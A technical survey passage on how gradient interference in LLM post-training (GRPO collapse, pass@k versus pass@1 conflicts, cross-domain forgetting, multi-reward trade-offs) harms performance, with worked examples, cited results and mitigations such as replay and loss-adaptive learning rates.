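| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training set | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

The average gains are all positive, but single benchmarks are noisy. The 3B model's whole average gain comes from one small test, AMC, where its score rose from 35.0 to 47.5. The changes on the other four tests roughly cancel.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on right answers raised their likelihood more than ordinary GRPO did, but the average score was 1.3 points lower, at 39.8. The likelihood of sampled right answers is therefore an unreliable guide to accuracy.

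### Collapse in search agents

The problem can get much worse when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions by writing search queries, reading the results and searching again if necessary. Only the final answer earns a reward. With GRPO, these models often improve for a while and then fail completely.

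Their theorem extends the analysis of lazy likelihood displacement to several rounds of search. It names two factors that hold a right answer back or push it down:

1. The model gives the wrong answers low probability. The residual on a penalised token is 0.1 if the token's probability is 0.9, but 0.9 if its probability is 0.1, so the push is nine times as strong.
2. The wrong answers have hidden embeddings similar to those of the right ones, so a push on one carries over to the other.

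Search creates both conditions. Retrieved text is unlike the model's own writing, so the model is less certain of its next words, and this uncertainty grows with each round of search. Right and wrong answers also often share a good first query. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer's search.

In that run, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, collapse had three phases. At first the reward rose while the likelihood of right answers stayed flat. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120 the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients grew very large and the reward collapsed. In one-step tests between steps 120 and 140, the update lowered the likelihood of right answers on more than half of the questions.

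Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral, in which lower likelihood leads to larger residuals and stronger penalties, which lower the likelihood further. The model's predictions became more spread out before the collapse, whereas squeezing would have made them sharper. Penalising good queries that the model already favours would spread its predictions out, as with the penalty on A.

The theorem describes infinitely small steps, so the harm it predicts is first-order. The last phase may also include overshooting, because the gradients grew sharply. Restarting from step 120 with half the learning rate would help separate the two effects.

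The fix, LLDS, adds a loss whenever an update makes part of a right answer less likely. It applies only to queries or final answers whose total log-probability has fallen, and within those, only to the tokens that became less likely. A weight of 0.01 delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight of 0.2 kept training stable. This supports the explanation, although any term that keeps the model near its earlier predictions might also stabilise training.

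The table gives the average share of exact answers on seven question sets. PPO tends to be more stable than GRPO in this setting.

| Model | GRPO | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.312 | 0.303 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.325 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.350 | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.385 | 0.483 |

The GRPO scores are from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain comes from longer training. For the 7B base model, the gain is 0.130 over GRPO but only 0.049 over PPO. A variant that protects the final answer less raised the 3B base model to 0.440, mainly because the model no longer stopped after a single search.

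### What models learn from wrong answers alone

Penalties also have a strong case in their favour. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems using only its right answers or only its wrong ones. They measured pass@k (at least one right answer in k tries) on a separate set of problems:

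| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with right answers weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

A model trained only with penalties for wrong answers did almost as well as GRPO on the first try and kept all of its original range. Training only on right answers narrowed that range. It also didn't improve Qwen3-4B at all, while penalties alone worked about as well as GRPO on that model.

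Zhu and colleagues derive the same redistribution of scores as in the squeezing effect. Their result differs because the model wrote the penalised answers itself, so most of them were fairly likely. In the four-answer example, suppose B and C are both right. Rewarding a sampled B takes probability from C, whereas penalising a sampled A raises the probability of both B and C. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

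For plain gradient steps on freshly sampled whole answers, penalising every wrong answer gives the same average update as rewarding every right one. The two rewards differ only by a constant, called a baseline, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient in this setting. The differences in the table must therefore come from factors this average doesn't include, such as small groups of samples, repeated updates on the same answers and Adam's rescaling.

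The result also depends on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either kind of answer alone, but less than with both.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without reasoning when it trained only on right answers, and eventually produced garbled text when it trained only on wrong ones.

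The first model did best on validation when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Wrong answers are therefore useful, but a model usually needs some right ones too.

### When penalties help and when they harm

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on the probability of the penalised token. Tang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on different tokens in wrong answers. Stronger penalties on the most likely fifth of tokens made the model's predictions more varied, and stronger penalties on the least likely fifth made them less varied, as the softmax calculation predicts. *BAPO* (2025) also found a danger in penalising unlikely tokens. Loosening the clipping limit for penalties let more of these tokens into the updates, and the model got worse and lost variety faster.

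Penalties are also riskier when another model, or a much older version of the same model, wrote the wrong answers. The current model may already assign these answers very low probability, but training keeps pushing them down because they stay in the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that the objective then has no lower limit on their scores, which eventually makes the model degenerate. Changing the baseline to weaken the penalties helps, but the model then learns less from wrong answers. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that generate answers and train at the same time, where the pushes from right and wrong answers stop balancing and training becomes unstable.

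It is harder to decide how to treat text that wrong answers share with right ones. Near misses, the wrong answers most like right ones, do the most damage to right answers in GRPO, but they can also be the most useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that they give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. Discarding them would therefore waste information, which favours keeping them and exempting individual tokens from the penalty.

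Responses that end in a wrong answer can contain useful reasoning. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used supervised training to teach models to imitate mathematical reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.2 on general reasoning after this training, compared with 51.4 after imitating correct reasoning, and its mathematics scores were almost identical. GRPO would have lowered the probability of all the reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

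The right balance between learning from successes and learning from failures may change during training. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming problems. Extra weight on successes quickly made the models' outputs less varied. Extra weight on failures gave fast early progress, but the parameter changes then stayed concentrated in a single direction, and pass@100 and performance on mathematics got worse. The hidden states of failed answers differed so much that their contributions largely cancelled, apart from a shared push against tokens that aren't code.

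Decugis and colleagues therefore recommend balanced weights early in training and more weight on failures later. They also found that the entropy of a model's predictions, the usual measure of their variety, didn't correlate with pass@100. A model can spread probability over many responses without finding more right answers, so pass@k is a better test of whether penalties have preserved useful variety.

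## Reinforcement learning on many prompts at once

A batch in reinforcement learning usually contains dozens or hundreds of prompts. Training on one answer can interfere with learning from another, whether they answer the same prompt or different ones. We track this through the success probability p(x), the chance that one sampled answer to prompt x is right.

Training raises success probabilities, so an update moves the weights along the gradient of p instead of against it. A small step of size η on prompt x changes the success probability of another prompt x′ by about

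Δp(x′) ≈ η ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′).

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) call this relationship prompt interference. It is the first-order rule with −p as the loss, so if the gradients conflict, a small step that makes the model better at x makes it worse at x′.

The gradient ∇p(x) is the average of ∇log π(y|x) over sampled answers y, with wrong answers counted as zero. The gradient is therefore zero for a prompt that the model never solves. It is also zero for a prompt that the model always solves, because the success probability can't rise further.

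### Training for many attempts at the expense of the first

Some tasks let a user sample several answers and keep one that passes a check, such as a set of tests for a program. Developers can train for this use directly by maximizing pass@k, the average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single answer passes and k is the number of answers sampled. Pass@1 is the average of p. Walder and Karkhanis reported in 2025 that training for pass@k can lower pass@1, even though raising p on any prompt raises both measures. This matters to anyone who has time for only one answer or no reliable way to check it.

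On any single prompt the two aims agree. The gradient of pass@k for prompt x is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p(x),

which points the same way as ∇p(x). The factor in front is the prompt's weight in the average. For k = 8 it is 3.8 if the model solves the prompt 10% of the time, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. Hard prompts therefore dominate the update, and easy ones hardly count.

Write g₁ and gₖ for the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k over all prompts, w(x) for the weight of prompt x, and a(x) = ∇p(x) · g₁ for its agreement with the pass@1 gradient. Barakat and colleagues show that

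gₖ · g₁ = mean(w a) = mean(w) ‖g₁‖² + cov(w, a).

The second form follows from the definition of covariance, since the mean of a(x) is ‖g₁‖². Its first term is never negative, so training for pass@k conflicts with pass@1 only if the heavily weighted prompts have low enough agreement for a negative covariance to outweigh that term. If no two prompts conflict, pass@k and pass@1 can't conflict for any k.

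A larger k makes the weights more unequal. The weight at a success probability of 0.1 is 4.5 times the weight at 0.8 when k is 2, and about 37,000 times when k is 8. If the prompts that oppose g₁ are all harder than the rest, which may not be true of real prompts, conflict is certain once k is large enough.

### Why a small step guarantees the harm

Suppose that gₖ · g₁ is at most −δ, where δ is positive. After one plain gradient step of size η on pass@k, the change in pass@1 is at most

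−ηδ + Cη²,

where C depends on k and on limits to the slope and curvature of the model's log-probabilities. For any η below δ/C this is negative, so pass@1 must fall. If η is also below a second limit, pass@k must rise at the same time.

The theorem guarantees harm for any step size below its upper limit, so this condition is not advice to choose a small step. Lowering the learning rate makes the fall per step smaller but more certain. Above the limit, the theorem does not establish whether harm occurs.

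A two-prompt example from the same paper shows both ranges. The model chooses between answers A and B, and gives B the probability σ(θ · ψ), where θ holds the model's two weights, ψ describes the prompt and σ is the function from the DPO loss. The easy prompt has ψ = (1, −0.1) and the right answer is A. The hard prompt has ψ = (1, 0.1) and the right answer is B. With θ = (−2, −2) the model usually chooses A on both prompts, so it usually gets the easy one right and the hard one wrong. The two ψ vectors are almost identical but the prompts need opposite answers, so the gradients of their success probabilities have a cosine of −0.98.

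In training for pass@10, the hard prompt has a weight of 3.9 and the easy one about 0.0000002. The two terms of the identity are 0.0007 and −0.0033, so the inner product of the pass@10 and pass@1 gradients is −0.0026. The table shows the exact results of one step on pass@10:

| Step size η | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.858 | 0.100 | 0.479 | 0.825 |
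| 1 | 0.836 | 0.117 | 0.476 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.718 | 0.211 | 0.465 | 0.953 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.956 | 0.495 | 0.642 |

At η = 1, pass@1 falls by 0.0027, almost exactly the change predicted from the inner product. At η = 30, pass@1 is higher than at the start, but the larger step doesn't fix the problem, because the model now solves the hard prompt and fails the easy one, and pass@10 has dropped sharply.

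Because the inner product is symmetric, training for pass@1 should also lower pass@10. A step of 5 on pass@1 raises it only from 0.479 to 0.481 and lowers pass@10 from 0.825 to 0.812. The easy prompt's success probability rises, while the hard prompt's falls from 0.100 to 0.093.

### Measurements on mathematics and code

Barakat and colleagues looked for this conflict in two DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They selected mathematics problems that the models solved either very often or very rarely. The gradients of most hard problems opposed the average gradient. In the 8-billion-parameter model, applying the pass@k weights changed the average agreement from +0.0028 to −0.0011. Because the test excluded problems of medium difficulty and used gradients only from the final hidden layer, it is weak evidence of how common the conflict is in ordinary training.

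On programming problems, 5.6% of prompt pairs conflicted in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, on different problem sets. Some of these conflicts are probably sampling noise. The Qwen model's most negative pair is two problems that it solved in every sample, and the true gradient of a success probability of 1 is zero.

The strongest evidence comes from training runs. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs, each fitting adapters to 2,000 math problems. They tested the model on 500 other problems, with 32 answers to each, and measured the cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients on those problems.

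| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7007 | 0.8380 | +0.032 |
| 125 | 0.6979 | 0.8448 | −0.066 |
| 250 | 0.6919 | 0.8501 | −0.154 |
| 375 | 0.6846 | 0.8503 | −0.133 |
| 500 | 0.6767 | 0.8545 | −0.246 |

Pass@8 rose by about 1.7 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.4. The gradients were nearly at right angles at the start, so measuring them before training would not have predicted the drop. The cosine between them had become negative by step 125, and 2.1 points of the drop in pass@1 came after that step.

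That timing fits the explanation well. But without a matching set of runs trained for pass@1, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from the pass@8 weights and how much from 500 steps of training on this data. The learning rate was also the same in every run. If the harm is first-order, a run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps should show about the same fall.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

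Ordinary reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect, raising pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Nguyen, La and colleagues studied this in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), using two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model with GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, in batches of 64, and sampled eight answers to each problem.

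In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four test sets rose throughout training. Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The trained model was more likely than the base model to solve a typical problem at the first attempt, but it left more problems unsolved after 256 attempts.

To look for interference, Nguyen and colleagues had the base model write four solutions to each training problem before training began. They kept these solutions fixed and tracked the average change in the log-probability of the right ones:

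Δ⁺ = mean of [log π_after(y⁺|x′) − log π_before(y⁺|x′)].

They call a negative value negative interference. The value became more negative as training went on, and the log-probabilities of all the stored solutions, both correct and incorrect, changed by larger amounts. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the likelihood of correct solutions to the test problems went with larger drops in pass@128.

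#### Where the lost probability went

Δ⁺ can be negative even when the model has become better at a problem. Suppose the base model gives each of four correct solutions a probability of 0.1, so it succeeds 40% of the time. After training, one of them has a probability of 0.82 and the other three have 0.01 each. The model now succeeds 85% of the time, but the average log-probability of the four solutions has fallen by 1.2 nats. The model may also have moved probability to correct solutions that the base model did not produce in its four attempts.

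Training clearly concentrated the models on fewer solutions to some extent. Average accuracy rose while the stored right solutions became less likely, and the trained models increasingly wrote solutions that were already likely under the base model. The correlation with pass@128 doesn't settle why the stored solutions became less likely either, because concentrating on fewer solutions can lower both their likelihood and pass@128.

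Pass@256 avoids this problem because it counts any right answer. The test problems were not part of the training, so changes in performance on them must come from updates on other problems. The fall in pass@256 is therefore good evidence of harm across problems, but it doesn't show that the problems' success gradients conflicted. The model may have learned to use its most likely approach more often in general, which helps on most problems but removes the occasional success on others.

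One such habit was visible in the Qwen models, which sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and training made the models almost entirely stop writing code. On Minerva, one of the test sets, code had been more accurate. GRPO still raised the smaller Qwen model's first-attempt accuracy on Minerva from 16.8% to 24.0%, but pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

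#### Winner takes all

Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy improved mostly on problems whose correct solutions were already likely under the base model, and tended to fall on problems whose correct solutions were unlikely. They attribute this to a winner-take-all effect that Schaul and colleagues described in 2019 as a cause of plateaus in deep reinforcement learning and called ray interference.

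The effect occurs only when tasks conflict through shared weights and the model learns from its own attempts, so that tasks it already does well on produce more successes to learn from. The task it does better on then gets the larger update, which makes the model worse at the other. In the two-prompt example, a step on pass@1 favours the easy prompt because its gradient is about a third longer than the hard prompt's.

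GRPO puts hard prompts at a further disadvantage because a group with no right answer gives no training signal. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight will have no right answer, and those groups do nothing to counteract the effect of the other problems.

Clipping did little to prevent this, because it applies only to sampled answers and doesn't limit the same update's effect on other text. The share of tokens whose probability had moved outside the clipping range stayed stable on the training batch but kept growing on the stored solutions.

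#### Training only on problems the model gets wrong

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's greedy answer, the one it produces by always taking the most likely next token, is wrong. SELF also adds a small supervised loss on the base model's own answers to keep them from becoming too unlikely. The table averages the results over the four test sets, and its second column of scores is for 256 or more attempts.

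| Model and training | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, none | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 30.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SELF | 29.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, none | 23.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 38.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SELF | 37.7 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, none | 9.7 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 20.5 | 53.4 |
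| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SELF | 20.8 | 63.0 |

When the models had many attempts at each problem, SELF beat GRPO on every test set with every model. SELF beat the base model in nine of the twelve cases, while GRPO did so in only two. Some of the results behind the averages are uneven, and two of the test sets have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth more than three points.

On the first attempt, SELF did slightly worse than GRPO with both Qwen models, but by less than a point on average. A larger drop might have been expected, because SELF, like training for pass@k, puts more weight on harder problems. The supervised loss may have protected the easy problems, but it is hard to say which change mattered without testing each one separately.

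Nguyen and colleagues also tried the method from Zhu and colleagues that gives right answers a small weight and relies mainly on penalties. It had worked well in the original experiment, but in this one average accuracy began to fall before step 300.

### Several domains

Conflict can also arise between whole groups of prompts. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on code, then mathematics, then question answering, then creative writing. The mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. The code score fell only about two points after the code stage.

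The cosine between the average gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero over the whole model, which gave little sign of conflict. But the cosine was consistently negative in some attention and feed-forward modules and positive in others, so part of the conflict cancelled out in the total. The cosines for individual modules were also small.

The cosines also come from a separate run, in which Ding and colleagues trained on all four domains together. Every batch in that run contained mathematics and could repair harm as it occurred. The large fall happened while the model trained on question answering alone, when the mathematics gradient may have been quite different.

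An exact formula for the change in the mathematics loss shows why. Write δ for the total change in the weights during the later stage, and g for the gradient of the mathematics loss when that stage begins. Then

ΔL = g · δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ,

where H̄ is a weighted average of the Hessian along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. If training on mathematics had converged, g is close to zero and the second term can dominate, as it does for C in the three-example model once the weights fit C exactly.

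This kind of harm comes from curvature, but not from a single step overshooting, so smaller steps wouldn't help if the run still ended at the same weights. Once the weights have moved, the mathematics gradient is no longer zero, and later updates may conflict with it. Detecting this conflict requires measuring that gradient repeatedly during training on question answering.

#### Repairing one domain

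Ding and colleagues took the final model and trained it on mathematics again for 135 steps. They compared it with a model trained on all domains jointly and with one that had a similar short refresh on all four:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Questions | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain after another | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| All domains jointly | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
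| Refresh on all four | 63.5 | 51.1 | 62.6 | 86.1 | 65.8 |
| Refresh on mathematics | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

The mathematics refresh restored nearly all of the lost mathematics performance, with little loss in the other domains. The refreshed model does well at both mathematics and question answering, so the two are unlikely to need incompatible weights. The sequence of training had produced weights that worked well for question answering but were worse for mathematics than they needed to be.

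The order of training mattered too. Training on question answering after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 6.6 points, while training on mathematics after question answering lowered the question-answering score by only 0.3. The first-order rule predicts equal effects on the two losses for small steps from the same weights, and it does not apply to whole runs or to scores on different tests. Still, a difference this large suggests that the mathematics score was more sensitive to changes in the weights.

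In a second repair, which needed no training, Ding and colleagues reset selected weights to their values from before the question-answering stage. They chose neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot, and had changed in opposite directions when the model learned the two domains. Resetting 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20% of the lost mathematics score, whereas resetting a random 1.3% lowered the score slightly. Resetting a larger selection that also included parts of the attention layers, 9.8% in all, recovered 57%. Question-answering performance hardly fell with either selection.

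This experiment is better evidence of local damage than the cosines, because it measures the effect of changing the weights. It is weaker evidence that opposite directions mark the harmful weights, because choosing neurons only by their activity, with the same number from each layer, worked just as well as the full method. The selection rules also differed by only about half a point to a point, in single training runs.

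Curvature measurements are consistent with some directions being more sensitive than others. At the end of the mathematics stage, the mathematics loss was about 4.5 to 7.4 times as curved along the larger set of reset weights as along comparable random directions. By the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along those weights had become negative. We can't tell how much of the damage came from each term of the formula without the average curvature over the whole change.

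In Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from another family, the question-answering stage lowered the mathematics score by only 0.6 points, and a refresh then raised it by 1.2. Both changes are too small to add much to the main result.

### Several rewards for the same answer

Training can also combine several aims on every prompt. A developer who wants answers that are correct, clear and short might add up a reward for each. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied cases where some of these rewards rise while another falls.

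Their covariance law describes what happens if training could adjust the probability of each answer separately, in favour of answers with a higher combined score s. The average of reward rₘ then changes by about

Δrₘ ≈ η × mean over prompts of cov(rₘ, s),

where the covariance is taken over the model's answers to one prompt. A reward improves if the answers that earn it also tend to have high combined scores.

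For example, suppose half of a model's answers are long and correct, and half are short, clear and wrong. If correctness, brevity and clarity each add one point, the long answers score 1 and the short ones score 2. The covariance between correctness and the combined score is −0.25, so training lowers accuracy at a rate of 0.25η. A smaller step slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, while giving correctness a weight above 2 makes accuracy rise instead.

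Lu and Jiang trained three small Qwen models on mathematics problems, each with ten methods of combining rewards. They counted a reward as harmed if it fell clearly from its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of the 30 runs, and the reward that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, so the model mattered more than the method of combining rewards.

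The drop in accuracy came largely from combining the rewards. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained for accuracy alone, its accuracy ended at 0.535, down 0.06 from its peak. With all three rewards, it ended at 0.359, down 0.14 from its peak. That was still well above its accuracy before training, so the model lost only part of its earlier gains.

The covariance law doesn't explain this fall. On almost every training prompt, accuracy had positive or zero covariance with the combined score, so the law predicted that accuracy would not decline. The law assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, and it covers only one small step. The cause must be something it leaves out, such as the shared weights, the size of the steps or differences between the training and test problems.

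The law did better on a set of instructions where one of the rewards was for helpfulness. The helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of the training prompts, far more than any other reward did, and helpfulness fell slightly during training.

#### Adjusting the weights of the rewards

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a reward's weight whenever that reward's covariance with the update falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and the share of answers that counted as short fell from 0.959 to 0.859.

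At that setting the covariance never reached its target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, to 74% of the total. Setting the target within the covariance's usual range brought no improvement. The gain may therefore come mostly from steadily increasing the accuracy weight during training, which a fixed schedule could also do.

COVER also failed when a reward collapsed quickly. In a summarization task, one reward measured how much of the important content a summary covered, and another measured how faithful it was to the source. With equal weights on the rewards, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Faithfulness rose, but coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054, and COVER did not prevent or reverse the drop in coverage.

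## Ways to reduce the harm and how to check that they worked

A smaller step prevents overshoot harm but only spreads first-order harm over more steps. Warm-up and gradient clipping have a similar effect because they also shorten some updates. When gradients conflict, reducing the harm requires changing either the examples in the batch or the direction of the update.

### Smaller steps at equal progress

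A run with a lower learning rate may forget less only because it has learned less, so a fair test compares runs that have made the same progress on the new task.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned each of four models of about a billion parameters at several learning rates and compared checkpoints with the same training loss. At any given loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities.

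Their explanation is that the training loss falls more and more slowly along each update, while the model's activations keep moving away from their original values at a nearly constant rate. A long step therefore changes the model more for the same reduction in training loss. In an extreme case from the three-example model, steps of 0.5 and 1.5 on A leave the same loss on A, but the longer step moves the weights three times as far. Rofin and colleagues also found that starting from a checkpoint with higher curvature had the same effect as raising the learning rate, as expected if overshooting is part of the cause.

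Equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on new questions, so test scores are also useful. Four other experiments report them:

- Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and varied the learning rate and batch size. They tracked the average score on nine earlier abilities.
- *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained a model on mathematics and tested how well it still followed instructions.
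- Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors and tracked four general tests.
- *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on examples of reasoning. The table gives its scores on a mathematics competition and the change in instruction following.

| Experiment | Settings | New task | Change in earlier abilities |
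|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Best for the new task | Gain of 36.8 | −8.5 |
| | Best for both | Gain of 34.6 | −1.4 |
| *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.1 | −19.5 |
| | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3 | −5.1 |
| Prashant and colleagues | Best for the new task | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| | Small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, one epoch | 44.3 | −9.9 |
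| | Rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, two epochs | 39.0 | −22.6 |

In the first two experiments, gentler settings avoided most of the forgetting, and the model learned the new task almost as well. Joshi and colleagues found the same when they trained the model to use tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on other tasks. In the third experiment, the model learned much less at the small learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether smaller steps avoid harm when the model learns the same amount.

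A lower learning rate isn't always safer. In the last experiment, the lower rate did more damage even after twice as many epochs, when the model had nearly caught up on the new task. A model may go through a phase of imitating long reasoning badly, and a low rate would keep it in that phase longer.

Gentler settings sometimes can't achieve the same gain. On bar exam questions, ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues capped that loss at 3 points, the gain fell to 7.3. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that sees the reference answer guides the model's own attempts, gained 18.5 points within the same limit.

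Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested how far smaller steps can reduce forgetting. They pre-trained small models on English to a fixed loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to a fixed loss at different learning rates. Lower rates preserved English better, but with diminishing returns. Eventually, halving the rate doubled the number of steps and the model forgot just as much. The remaining forgetting can't come from single steps that overshoot.

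### Warm-up, clipping and steps that depend on the loss

Warm-up starts training at a very low learning rate and raises it over the first steps. This makes sense because Rofin and colleagues found that the learning rate affected the model's activations mostly early in training. But their runs already included a warm-up, and Prashant and colleagues used one over the first 5% of steps in their ordinary runs. The models in both studies still forgot a good deal, so a short warm-up isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

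Clipping shortens any gradient that is longer than a chosen threshold. Under plain gradient descent, this limits the length of each step. Adam's update is proportional to m/(√v + ε), where m is a running average of the gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If clipping shortens every gradient by the same factor, m and √v shrink by that factor too, so the update hardly changes until √v is about as small as ε.

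Prashant and colleagues tested gradient clipping on two models. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average drop in earlier abilities only from 9.6 to 8.3 points in Qwen3-4B, and from 9.0 to 8.5 in Llama-3-8B. A threshold of 0.0001 protected them better, but accuracy on the new facts fell from about 83% to 59% and 63%, respectively. Learning began to suffer at a threshold of 0.001, probably because a gradient of that length in a model with four billion weights has entries of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, close to Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸. Clipping is still useful against an occasional very long gradient.

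Their own method, FINCH, adjusts the learning rate to the loss. It relies on the fact that, under mild conditions, the length of a cross-entropy gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. If the current batch has loss ℓ, a plain gradient step can therefore raise the average loss on old examples by at most

C₁η√ℓ + C₂η²ℓ,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term covers the worst possible conflict between the gradients and the second covers curvature. FINCH makes η proportional to 1/√ℓ, using a smoothed loss, which keeps the first term constant. When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles, up to a fixed maximum.

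Across three tasks and two models, ordinary fine-tuning lost a total of 61.9 points on the general tests and FINCH lost 3.9, with similar performance on the new tasks. This suggests that much of the forgetting in the ordinary runs was avoidable. However, Prashant and colleagues selected the ordinary runs only by their scores on the new task. As the chemistry experiment shows, a slightly lower constant learning rate might have reduced the difference.

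### Mixing in old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the training batches. Each old example then contributes its own gradient, which helps keep the rest of the batch from raising its loss. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

Many developers don't have the original training data, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues sampled text from the model before fine-tuning and added a second loss:

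L = L_new + λ L_replay.

L_replay can be the ordinary loss on the old text or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The residual for the KL loss is the current probabilities minus the original ones. This residual is zero at the start, so the KL loss does not affect the first step. It pulls the predictions back only after they have changed.

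Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematics. The KL loss prevented the most forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or generated, but the ordinary loss was only slightly worse. The difference was much larger when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. Llama's training data isn't public, so they used another model's training text as one substitute. Replaying this text with the KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, while replaying it with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest that the ordinary loss forces the model to learn the unfamiliar text, whereas the KL loss only trains it to keep its old predictions on that text.

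Replay can also help the model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay made target data up to 2.06 times as efficient in one setting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. Replay also works with larger steps. Marek and colleagues used it to fine-tune quickly at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. *GeRe* (2025), a method that replays general text, reports that models retained general knowledge at much higher learning rates. Replay can therefore also reduce overshoot harm, because later steps repair some of the damage from earlier ones.

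### Choosing and ordering the data

One can also leave out new examples that do harm, instead of adding old ones. EVIC, Liang and colleagues' method, repeatedly selects the samples that currently help the dataset as a whole. Yang reports that this raised the average score of Mistral-7B by more than 4 points, with as few as half the training steps of ordinary mixing.

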